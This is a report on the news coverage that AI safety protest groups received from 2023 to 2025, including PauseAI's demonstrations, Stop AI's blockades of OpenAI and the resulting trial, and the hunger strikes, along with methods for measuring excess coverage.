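# Media attention from AI safety protests, blockades and hunger strikes, 2023 to 2025

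## The groups that protested and how news attention is counted

Between 2023 and 2025, several small groups protested against the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They held placards outside offices in London, San Francisco and Brussels, sat down in front of the gate of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), and in September 2025 went on hunger strike outside two of its main rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all claimed that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. In this report, "AI risk" means only that danger, not other harms such as lost jobs or faked images.

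The crowds were small, so any effect they had depended largely on news coverage. "Attention" here means both the news stories and the interest people show by searching, opening pages or watching videos. No published study appears to trace the whole path from protest to news coverage to public interest. The available evidence consists of some published figures, tallies that activists keep about themselves, and simple counts that anyone can make from a news archive.

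The protesters fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to human extinction. Several companies are openly trying to build AGI, which Stop AI, one of the protest groups, defines as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. The protesters argue that such a system could take over AI research, repeatedly improve its own design, and become far more intelligent than humans. No experiment, they say, can prove in advance that it will never pursue a goal that leads to human extinction, and humans have already wiped out many less intelligent species. PauseAI US cites surveys of AI researchers for a 1 in 6 chance of extinction, while Stop AI put the chance above 99 per cent in an October 2024 press release. An organiser who defended that figure in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) also conceded that the group's range for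 expert opinion, 14 to 30 per cent, combined two surveys that do not belong in one range.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, but the group's list of protests includes gatherings in London and San Francisco a few days earlier. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the Fortune reporter Goldman (2026) traces the group's name to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute has since become PauseAI's largest funder.

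PauseAI Global, the international body, wants developers to pause work on the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist, and says it does not want a permanent stop. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists PauseAI among the groups that do not allow members to engage in any illegal activity. Participants in PauseAI's protests commit to a code of conduct that begins with a pledge against physical and verbal aggression.

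PauseAI's size is harder to determine. In an undated funding roadmap, it claims more than 2,000 members on its server on Discord, a chat platform, and more than 100 volunteers. The volunteer count is the better guide to how many people did any work, since joining a chat server is quick and doesn't commit anyone to protesting. PauseAI's staff page names leaders for groups in thirteen countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Serbia.

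The same roadmap reports that PauseAI had only about €90,000 in the bank and that almost everyone involved was a volunteer. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, a Dutch foundation registered in February 2024 holds the funds, which come from donations, grants and merchandise. The foundation's first accounts cover the period from its registration to the end of 2025, with an annual report due within six months after that, so for most of the protest years outsiders had no yearly accounts to check. PauseAI also had a grant of $10,000 a month in Google advertising, which matters for any later argument about searches because some people will have reached its website through an advertisement rather than a news story.

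PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology. It makes much the same demand and has the same rule about the law. Elmore started as a lone organiser, living on individual donations of roughly $400 to $10,000 and a grant from Lightspeed, a philanthropic funding programme, according to her account in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. By 2024 the group had revenue of $288,000 and expenses of $249,000, according to Lucidodata, a website that compiles charities' tax filings. *Local Group Leader*, an undated advertisement for volunteers, describes it as active in 20 American cities. Its demonstrations still stayed small, which Elmore explained on a podcast by saying that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

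Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for a variety of reasons, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A reporter who interviews demonstrators may therefore write a story about jobs or copyright that names PauseAI but never mentions extinction, which complicates any count of the group's coverage.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikers

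Stop AI began in 2024 as a split from PauseAI over whether to break the law. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

Their new group, Stop AI, asked for far more than a pause. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently, break up the companies devoted to building general-purpose AI, and destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Under its proposal, governments would first destroy any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about what GPT-4 took, and then lower the limit to 10¹², ten trillion times less. Elsewhere, Stop AI calls for OpenAI to be shut down.

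The organisers planned to break the law, but had a strict rule against violence. They would block OpenAI's entrance, go to jail, and return to block it again until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person committed a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results, according to the post on the barricade. The group was tiny. That post mentions three organisers (its writer and the two founders), and by April 2026 Goldman referred to five co-leaders. Neither the proposal nor the post gives a membership figure or names a funder. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025.

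The hunger strikers of 2025 acted more as individuals than as a group. Transformer counted a handful of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi fits the label "independent" better than Reichstadter, who may still have belonged to Stop AI when he fasted, since Goldman gives only the year of his removal. Both men addressed the companies directly, while PauseAI and Stop AI directed their main demands at governments. The strikers had little need for a rule on law-breaking, since refusing food on a public pavement is not ordinarily a crime, or for funds, since the burden of a fast falls mostly on the person fasting.

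### Why the organisers wanted coverage

Until about 2023, most people who worked on AI risk took jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks, and tried to persuade colleagues and officials. Most of the protesters had no such access. PauseAI US is a partial exception, since it lists direct meetings with lawmakers among its methods, alongside building a movement that makes the public's demands visible. The protesters also could not compete on money. In August 2025, investors and executives close to the industry launched a network of political funds with more than $100 million, roughly a thousand times the bank balance in PauseAI's roadmap.

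PauseAI was open about seeking media coverage as a low-cost way to have an impact. Its guide for organisers says that a protest with a single participant can have a big impact, especially if it gets some media attention. A later version tells organisers to decide on their demand and then write a press release, which PauseAI offers to help with. Under its roadmap, PauseAI would have hired a press director if funding reached €600,000, and a public relations agency with an international media campaign at €1.2 million.

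Stop AI needed coverage even more, because its plan depended on mass participation. Citing research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, the group argues that campaigns which draw 3.5 per cent of a population into active peaceful protest have a very high success rate. It aims to reach that share in the United States, which is about 12 million people. By Stop AI's own description, the research concerned the overthrow of tyrannical governments, which is a different goal from stopping an industry. Three organisers could not recruit 12 million people themselves, so the blockades had to be newsworthy enough for strangers to hear of them and decide to join.

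Trazzi described a more direct route. He had attended a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating, and he told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is to get "some immediate attention", come every day and be annoying. On this account, coverage is aimed at the company and works by embarrassing it. The two routes call for different evidence. If a protest works through the public, searches and opinion should move after the stories appear, whereas a few stories that executives read might be enough to embarrass a company.

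Some people on the activists' side of the argument doubted that coverage was worth having. The researcher Anton Leicht argued that a popular campaign would tie reasonable AI safety organisations to protesters whom the public sees as crackpots. A reader of Stop AI's announcement warned its organisers that the 99 per cent figure, in bold red type, was all anyone would notice. PauseAI shares the worry and asks its members to take extra care "to not look crazy". Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more favourable. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, it lists media attention, funding and networks among the resources a movement needs to grow. A count of stories cannot settle this dispute because it weights mocking and admiring articles equally.

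### Counting the stories

Researchers counting news stories usually start with a searchable archive. Media Cloud, a project with roots in American universities, collects articles from lists of news sites sorted by country and type. The user enters a phrase, picks a list and a range of dates, and gets the number of matching stories for each day. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, has broader coverage, with software that monitors news sites around the world and translates dozens of languages into English. The software also tries to classify the events in the stories, using a political science scheme with separate codes for demonstrations, hunger strikes and the obstruction of a passage. These codes are well suited to comparing the protests against AI companies, but the software can record an anniversary article about an old protest as a new protest.

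Both archives rely mainly on the text of web pages, which causes most of their faults. The collecting software may get only the headline and opening paragraph of a paywalled article, in which case a search misses any protest mentioned later in the text. This most affects the large subscription newspapers whose coverage activists value most. The archives also miss local broadcasts unless the station posts an article, even though an item on a San Francisco station's evening news may be the most-watched report a blockade gets. Archives of television captions fill part of this gap, but they cover a limited set of channels, and captions can get the names of little-known groups wrong.

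Other faults inflate the count. The largest is syndication, in which many outlets republish one story. A news agency sends a report to its subscribers, dozens of local papers post it automatically, and the archive records one reporter's work as dozens of stories. Exact copies are fairly easy to find by comparing texts. But some websites use software to reword other outlets' articles for advertising revenue, and duplicate filters miss these reworded versions, which may have almost no readers.

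The groups' names also make coverage harder to count. "Stop AI" and "pause AI" are ordinary English phrases, so a search that ignores capital letters will return stories about a senator who wants to stop AI scams, or about the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause before PauseAI existed. Adding a second search term, such as a founder's name or the street where the protest took place, removes these false matches but also excludes relevant stories that don't mention that detail.

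Press lists kept by the groups avoid some of these problems, because a volunteer can add a local radio interview or a paywalled article that no archive would catch. But at PauseAI the same team maintains the list and works to get articles published, so it is counting its own results. The roadmap's claim of more than 40 media appearances has no date, does not separate podcast interviews from reports on protests, and does not show how many of the appearances would have happened without the protests. Such a list is good evidence that a particular story exists but poor evidence of the total, and a story missing from it may still have been published.

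Audience figures come closest to measuring what the organisers cared about, which was how many people they reached. But outlets seldom publish how many people read a given story. The figures quoted instead are usually for the whole outlet, such as a newspaper's monthly visitors, most of whom never opened the article. Adding these figures across outlets counts the same person once for every site she visits, so a syndicated story can appear to have reached more people than live in the country. View counts on individual videos are better, though a view may last only a few seconds.

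### Excess coverage and a worked example

Whatever the source, a raw count overstates what a protest achieved, because some stories would have appeared anyway. The usual correction is to subtract a baseline, the normal daily level of coverage, which a researcher can estimate as the average over, say, the four weeks before the event. Excess coverage is the sum, over the days after the event, of that day's stories minus the baseline:

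E = Σ (sₜ − b), for t = 1, 2, …, T

Here sₜ is the number of stories on day t, b is the baseline and T is the number of days in the window.

In this example with invented numbers, a group holds a demonstration on a Monday evening. Over the previous four weeks, its name appeared in an average of 4 stories a day, 3 of them distinct and 1 a copy of another outlet's article. On Tuesday, 25 websites run a news agency's report of the demonstration, giving one original and 24 copies, and more copies appear later in the week.

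| Day (invented data) | All stories | Minus baseline of 4 | Distinct stories | Minus baseline of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 31 | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 16 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Thursday | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Friday | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Saturday | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 41 | 24 | 9 |

The excess is 41 stories if every copy is counted, but 9 if each distinct story is counted once. Copies have to be removed from the baseline as well as from the protest week. Removing them only from the protest week and still subtracting 4 stories a day gives 24 − 20 = 4, less than half the correct excess.

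Syndication can also change which protest ranks higher. Suppose the same group later stages a blockade, and 35 stories appear over five days, each by a different reporter. If we count every story, including copies, the blockade's excess is 35 − 20 = 15, compared with 41 for the demonstration. If we count only distinct stories, the blockade's excess is 35 − 15 = 20, compared with 9 for the demonstration.

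The full count gives some indication of how widely a story spread, since a copy in a small-town paper may reach readers who would never have seen the original. The distinct count is safer for comparing kinds of protest, because it rises only when another newsroom writes its own story, while one editor's decision at a news agency can change the full count by dozens.

Small increases in coverage could also be due to chance. If the daily number of distinct stories usually differs from its average by about 2, and each day's variation is independent of the last, a five-day total will usually differ from its average by about 2 × √5, or 4.5, even without a protest. An excess of 4 stories would therefore be ordinary. The demonstration's excess of 9 is twice the usual variation, which suggests an effect but does not prove one.

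The measured effect of a protest depends as much on the search terms as on the arithmetic. A little-known group has a baseline close to zero, so almost every story that names it counts as excess, and even a small protest looks like a success. Coverage of AI risk as a whole has a far higher baseline and fluctuates with product launches and warnings from famous scientists, so the same protest may not produce a noticeable increase. Timing can also make a protest look more effective than it was. Activists like to protest on the day of a summit or product launch because the event gives journalists a reason to write about them, but stories about AI risk would have increased that day anyway. Using the quiet weeks beforehand as the baseline therefore attributes coverage of the event to the protest. Counting only stories that mention the protest removes most of that error, but it misses articles that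 the protest prompted but that don't mention it.

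## PauseAI's lawful demonstrations and the coverage they got

PauseAI's demonstrations in these years ranged from two people with a table and a banner to about 60 people outside Google DeepMind. A few made international news, but many got little or no coverage. PauseAI's record of its first nine months of protests, from May 2023 to February 2024, has fifteen entries. Its press list links at least one story to five of them, and the organiser of a sixth says that it got good coverage. The list labels no stories as coverage of the other nine, which include protests in Melbourne and at the United Nations building in New York, though some of its unlabelled items may be about them. Even so, the best-known demonstrations got more coverage than PauseAI's protests usually did.

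### Brussels and London, May 2023

On 23 May 2023, five people protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and used the protest to ask governments for a pause and for a summit on the risks of AI. Volpicelli (2023) covered the protest for Politico the next day in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*. He called the demonstration "puny" and spent much of the article profiling Meindertsma and his month-old group, which had about 140 members on Discord. Euronews also covered the protest.

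Coverage by two international outlets was a lot for five protesters from a new group. The protest was well timed because Google's chief executive was in Brussels that week and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was touring Europe. Meindertsma had also arranged to see a European Commission cabinet official on the day of the protest, but the meeting did not go ahead as planned.

A few days earlier, Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart had held PauseAI's first British protest outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross, London. Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* reported that they put up a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. The Islington Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* later claimed that the local paper was the only outlet to report on the group's King's Cross protest in 2023. PauseAI also lists a Camden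 New Journal story about a DeepMind protest, which may be the same one.

On 24 May Altman spoke at University College London, and a few people protested outside. PauseAI marks this protest as not officially its own. A later essay on the website Future Humanism, a weak source for a headcount, puts the number at two or three protesters, against an audience of hundreds. The Verge's headline led with Altman and mentioned the protesters second: "Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause".

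### Meta, the October protest and Bletchley Park

Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, organised a protest at Meta in San Francisco in September 2023. PauseAI dates a San Francisco protest to 29 September, evidently this one, and again marks it as unofficial. There is no published headcount or list of the stories that followed. The evidence for coverage is a comment Elmore wrote three weeks after the protest under *TOMORROW*, her post on the online forum LessWrong announcing the next one. She said the Meta protest "got good media coverage", most of it in the two weeks afterwards.

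If she is right, a five-day count would have missed many of the stories. But extending the count to two weeks raises the usual chance variation in the total from 4.5 stories to about 7.5, assuming the same daily variation of 2 stories as in the earlier example. A researcher who waits for late stories therefore needs a larger excess before crediting the protest. Coverage was not always delayed, since Politico's article on Brussels appeared within a day.

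Elmore billed the protest of 21 October 2023 as the largest AI safety protest ever. It took place in seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Ottawa, Melbourne and Copenhagen. The British government was to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park less than two weeks later, and the protesters wanted governments there to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. One attendee in San Francisco put the turnout there at 30 to 40, and said they already knew about 80 per cent of those people from Bay Area circles that worry about AI risk. The same attendee guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by noticed the protest in two hours.

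PauseAI labels no story on its press list as coverage of the October protest. Before the protest, one commenter predicted that a few local outlets might pick it up and that everyone would forget it within a week. The organisers also filmed the protest and expected most people to see their message later, through shared pictures and videos, so a count of news stories leaves out that audience.

The Bletchley Park protest followed on 1 November. Organisers' figures suggest that about 20 people attended. The summit was major international news, but the only coverage PauseAI attributes to its protest there is an Islington Tribune story and a video interview by an outlet named Peeps.

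### What the autumn protests cost

Elmore called the Meta protest and the San Francisco protest in October financially cheap, putting their cost at around $2,000 each, excluding her own salary. The attendee who had estimated the crowd objected that the protesters bore most of the cost, because many of them could have spent the time on work worth $100 an hour or more, which would make the realistic cost more than $10,000. That is roughly consistent with 35 people spending two hours each at $100 an hour, which comes to $7,000, or $9,000 with Elmore's $2,000, not counting travel.

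Other commenters thought this too high. One suggested that a weekend hour is worth about half an ordinary working hour, and said the protest had been worth paying for. The relevant figure depends on who is using it. A donor pays the $2,000 and a share of the organiser's salary, but doesn't pay for the attendees' time. That time does matter to people deciding how researchers in a small field should spend their hours.

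The sharpest critic in the thread argued that people with any background in AI safety would nearly always do more good by writing papers or running experiments. The critic also said that raising awareness could not justify a protest, because practically everyone already knew about the problem. If that is right, even heavy coverage would have been worth little. Another commenter replied that well-educated people outside the technology industry had heard of AI wiping out humanity only in fiction.

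We cannot calculate a cost per story for any of these events. The Meta protest has a cost but no count of stories, and the October protest in San Francisco has a cost but no story labelled as coverage. The OpenAI protest of February 2024 has a count but no published cost. Dividing one protest's cost by another's count would give a figure that looked precise but applied to neither. For the San Francisco protest, we can calculate the cost per passer-by who noticed it, which was between $0.67 and $1 in cash, or between about $3.30 and $5 if the full cost was $10,000. Some of those passers-by will only have glimpsed a placard from a car.

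### OpenAI, February 2024

The protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024 has the longest list of stories. PauseAI names seven outlets: Bloomberg, VentureBeat, Futurism, ReadWrite, NewsBytes, BNN and NHK World Japan. All seven entries are labelled as coverage of the event itself, although some outlets may have rewritten another's report.

Much of this coverage led with OpenAI's military work or the protesters' actions rather than AI risk. Another version of PauseAI's press list gives the headlines of six stories about the protest. Two mention only OpenAI's military work: "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work" and "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests". Two more mention both military work and AGI, with military work first. The last two mention neither, and describe protesters who "surround" or "swarm" the building.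 None of the six mentions extinction or a loss of human control.

A story can cover extinction without mentioning it in the headline, and editors usually write the headlines. But many people see only the headline, and they would have learned that activists disliked OpenAI's dealings with the American military. Plenty of people object to military AI without believing that AI could end humanity. Two headlines mention both subjects, so the protesters probably raised both, and editors probably preferred a dispute about a company's current work to a forecast of extinction.

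The protest drew more stories than any other PauseAI protest of the period, but between zero and two of the headlines were about AI risk, depending on whether a mention of AGI counts. "Swarm" and "surround" were also odd words to use in headlines about a movement whose gatherings at the time drew a few dozen people at most. A reader of those headlines could have overestimated the crowd and come away with only a vague idea of the complaint.

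### Protests before the Seoul and Paris summits

On 13 May 2024, about a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. Gordon (2024) reported on them for TIME the same day in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, and counted about 20 people outside the British government's technology department in London. If every country had one protest of that size, about 260 people took part worldwide, and the real total was probably lower because London has tended to draw PauseAI's largest crowds. TIME's headline could describe a few hundred people or fewer as protesters "around the world" because they were spread across thirteen countries rather than gathered in one place.

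Gordon's article reported the event and added a good deal of explanation. It covered human extinction at some length and included the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that people were exploiting fear of the technology. The protesters' complaints were more varied. A freelance writer told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen since ChatGPT came out, though she said her main reason for protesting was fear of more dangerous systems to come. An Oxford student who gave a speech accused the companies of stealing other people's work. Wired also covered the protests in a story about the protesters' disagreements over how to stop AI.

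The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 gave protesters a less convenient reason for news coverage, because the hosts had given AI risk little room on the agenda. Baird and Miller (2025) complained in *International Paris AI Summit Protest* that the French government was "not discussing how to defend against the threat of extinction". Jacobsen (2025) made a milder version of the same complaint in *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*. PauseAI says the protests were larger than the previous year's and mentions Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as additions.

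Turnout in London did not grow, although more countries took part. The sign-up page for the protest in Parliament Square listed seven people as going, and the organisers' attendance figures were also low, which Miller has attributed to a lack of time to organise. The coverage PauseAI lists is a report in Westminster Extra, another local paper, which described the group's demand for a treaty and noted that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had not gone to Paris.

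### Google DeepMind, June 2025

PauseAI's largest protest up to that point took place outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 30 June 2025. An outside estimate of the turnout was about 60, and the organisers' figures appear to be nearer 75. PauseAI's sign-up page had listed 100 people as going.

Many of the protesters had also come to London for PauseAI's first conference there, held over the preceding weekend with around 60 volunteers from various countries. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) offered accommodation for up to 50 people and described having so many members in one place as a chance to hold the group's biggest protest and attract the public, the media and politicians. One protester had flown in from Philadelphia. The turnout is therefore a better measure of how many activists PauseAI could gather from several countries than of support in London.

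The demands were narrower than usual. At the Seoul summit Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises to test its most powerful models and report on the results. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group asked the company to do three things:

- count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
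- publish a timetable for future safety reports;
- name the government agencies and outside testers involved with each model, and give the dates of their tests.

PauseAI's "ultimate goal" was still a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. But this time it chose a concrete complaint itself, whereas in February 2024 editors had picked the most concrete one available.

The protesters also staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's offices. The Islington Tribune ran one article before it and another after. Although the protesters' demand was more limited, the second article, Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, opened with the warning that AI could wipe everybody out and explained the broken promises only later. Google DeepMind sent the paper a general statement that it was committed to developing AI safely and would continue to provide information.

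### The politicians' letter

Two months later, on 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The group's members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. In an exclusive, TIME reported 60 signatories from both houses of Parliament, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, along with four civil society organisations. The letter made essentially the same demands as the June protest.

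The press treated the letter as a story about politicians. Fortune covered it the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), and MLex, a regulatory news service, summarised it on 1 September (MLex, 2025). Neither TIME nor Fortune mentioned the June protest. Both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May. The shared mistake suggests that one reporter relied on the other or that both used the same material.

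TIME got more information from Google than the Islington Tribune had. In June, PauseAI had complained that Google refused to tell Fortune whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but only after releasing it to the public. This information was new and supported PauseAI's complaint. Google told Nolan that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the institute, but did not say when.

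The letter probably drew coverage because 60 parliamentarians signed it, and nothing in the articles suggests that the protest prompted reporters' interest. PauseAI ran both campaigns against the same company, and the protest may have energised volunteers who later wrote to their MPs, but PauseAI could have sent those emails without it. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK has pointed to the timing, but nothing public shows that the letter was the reason.

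The letter was also less about AI risk than the protest was. Most of TIME's article was about missing documents and an unkept promise, and its examples of catastrophe were terrorists designing a pathogen and hackers taking down critical infrastructure. PauseAI had gotten serious coverage of a company's conduct, but hardly any of its argument that AI could cause human extinction.

### Turnout and coverage compared

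In the table, an asterisk marks figures that come only from organisers. "Report" means a story mainly about the protest, "profile" a story mainly about the group, and "passing mention" a story about something else. The table lists only outlets that can be matched to each protest, so other stories may exist.

| Protest | Turnout | Outlets | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London, 19–22 May 2023 | 2 | Islington Tribune, possibly Camden New Journal | Report |
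| Microsoft, Brussels, 23 May 2023 | 5 | Politico, Euronews | Profile (Politico) |
| University College London, 24 May 2023 (unofficial) | 2 or 3 | The Verge, Express | Passing mention (The Verge) |
| Meta, San Francisco, 29 September 2023 (unofficial) | No figure | None named; "good" coverage, according to Elmore | Unknown |
| Seven cities, 21 October 2023 | 30–40 in San Francisco | None labelled | None labelled |
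| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | About 20* | Islington Tribune, Peeps | Report; video interview |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, 12 February 2024 | No figure | Bloomberg, VentureBeat, Futurism, ReadWrite, NewsBytes, BNN, NHK World Japan | Reports, several led by military work |
| Thirteen countries, 13 May 2024 | About 20 in London | TIME, Wired | Report (TIME); story on the protesters' disagreements (Wired) |
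| Around the Paris summit, February 2025 | 7 sign-ups in London* | Westminster Extra | Report |
| Google DeepMind, London, 30 June 2025 | About 60 | Islington Tribune | Preview and report |

Larger protests did not consistently get more coverage. Two international outlets covered a five-person protest in Brussels, while the October protest, which drew at least six times as many people in San Francisco alone, has no labelled story. A correlation would mean little with only ten protests, two of which lack headcounts. All the crowds were also small by the standards of ordinary political protest, so the table cannot show how much coverage a protest gets when hundreds of people attend, as they did at a London march in February 2026 for which PauseAI (2026) claims a turnout of more than 300.

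### Why PauseAI's press list overstates its reach

PauseAI's press list is the main source for several rows of the table, but much of the list is not protest coverage. The version with headlines has 21 entries, and PauseAI labels only seven as coverage of a particular protest. Six of those seven are about the same afternoon protest outside OpenAI.

The other entries include several interviews with Meindertsma and an opinion article that PauseAI wrote for TIME. The article shows that the group can get its own writing published, but not that a reporter took an interest. Other headlines concern an opinion poll, Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Altman's debt to Elon Musk and lack of interest in living on Mars. Articles like these are mainly about other subjects and may mention PauseAI in a sentence or two. PauseAI's fuller list also links to compilations of more than 20 podcasts and talks by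 its members, and more than 20 French podcasts featuring the director of PauseAI France. Most of these have no evident connection to a protest.

The list also gives every entry the same weight. Bloomberg and a small aggregator each get one line, with no indication of how many people read either story or how much of it was about PauseAI. Some entries, such as the Express story about the London protest of May 2023, cover protests that PauseAI itself classes as unofficial. PauseAI wrote the TIME article itself, the Fortune headline is about Altman and Musk, and Bloomberg was covering a protest that most headlines tied to the Pentagon. A supporter who sees those three names in the list may wrongly picture three large audiences reading about the danger of extinction.

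The version with headlines also leaves out Gordon's report on the thirteen-country protest, a full article in an international magazine. Gordon attended the protest and gave the extinction argument serious consideration. As a measure of attention to AI risk, the article matters more than several of the passing mentions that PauseAI included.

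## Stop AI's blockades and arrests, and the 2025 lockdown at OpenAI

A lawful demonstration usually ends the same afternoon, and reporters then have little reason to return to it. An arrest can lead to hearings, a trial and a sentence, each of which gives reporters something new to cover. Stop AI planned its campaign around arrests, so its history gives some idea of whether breaking the law brings longer coverage.

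It did bring longer coverage, with stories about a single February 2025 blockade still appearing eighteen months later. But most of the court dates attracted only a few local outlets. A subpoena served on Sam Altman in front of an audience and a 69-year-old woman's week in jail were covered much more widely.

### The sit-ins of autumn 2024

Stop AI announced a sit-in for noon on 21 October 2024 at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street in San Francisco. The group claimed in its press release that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading company offices and data centres. The organiser who explained the plan was more modest, saying that the sit-ins would be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many other communities working to restrict its data, hardware and uses.

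There is little local reporting on what happened next. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported in December 2025 that members already faced charges from 2024 when they returned to OpenAI in February 2025. Reichstadter told KQED that the group had blocked the doors "from October to February". That suggests the October sit-in went ahead, but KQED gives no date or arrest count for it. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* says only that police have arrested several members since 2024.

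Reichstadter also claimed that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". Neither KQED nor Gazetteer SF mentions any coverage from autumn 2024, so the evidence for his claim has to come from later events.

### The chained doors, February 2025

Stop AI advertised the protest of 22 February 2025 as a "legal protest" seeking justice for Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of misusing copyrighted data. Police had ruled his death a suicide, which the group disputed. The group said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to FOX 11's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

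Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that OpenAI should not exist if it was building something that it admitted could kill everyone. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's June 2026 press release, *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, OpenAI called 911, and officers told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When the protesters refused, the officers issued citations and had the chains cut.

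FOX 11, a Los Angeles television station, reported three arrests, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. KQED says police detained "several people", while the District Attorney mentions only citations. These accounts can all be true, because California police can arrest someone for a misdemeanour and then release them with a citation. Three is the only published count, at most half the number of people who had said they would risk arrest.

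The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can hardly have slowed OpenAI's work. Almost all its value to the organisers had to come from attention. The Chronicle, FOX 11 and KQED are the only outlets whose coverage can be matched to that day. KQED's reporter took photographs and interviewed Kirchner. Seven outlets had covered PauseAI's lawful protest against OpenAI a year earlier. FOX 11 mentioned "human extinction" in its first sentence, even though the group had advertised the blockade as about Balaji.

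### The subpoena served on Altman

In November 2025 Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with Steve Kerr, coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, when a man climbed up and served him with a subpoena to testify at the protesters' trial. Stop AI called the man its public defender, KQED describes him as a member of the defence team, and Morgan (2026), in a feature for UnHerd, calls him an investigator.

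KQED, Morgan and Goldman all say that the subpoena made national headlines, but none of them counts the stories. Goldman's sentence is almost the same as KQED's, so the three judgements are not quite independent. Still, reporters were bringing up the incident five months later, and they have shown no such interest in the autumn sit-ins.

Reichstadter rightly credited the blockades with the subpoena, since without the charges there would have been no trial at which to ask for Altman's testimony. A lawful demonstration cannot give protesters that opportunity. But the news story was about someone interrupting a famous executive, and a viewer could have followed it without learning why anyone had blocked his company's doors.

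The subpoena produced no testimony. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw it out, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. The court quashed it in December. Kaufmyn, one of the defendants, still hoped to reissue it when her trial began.

### The trial and the jail sentence

Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, were due to stand trial on 5 December 2025. The evening before, after another protest at OpenAI, Reichstadter was jailed for allegedly violating an order to stay away. KQED reported his arrest and the postponement of the trial to 29 January. The trial was then delayed by several more months, and Kaufmyn was the first of the three to face a jury.

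Shortly before Kaufmyn was due in court, she and about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since she had learned only the previous Thursday that she had to appear. She said "a lot of people" were probably watching the livestream.

Kaufmyn's lawyer argued a necessity defence, as the group had planned since 2024, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence. Stop AI had promised that this would be the first jury to hear about the extinction threat from AI. But the jury had to decide whether that threat excused chaining a door, and jurors could take the danger seriously and still convict. They found Kaufmyn guilty of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

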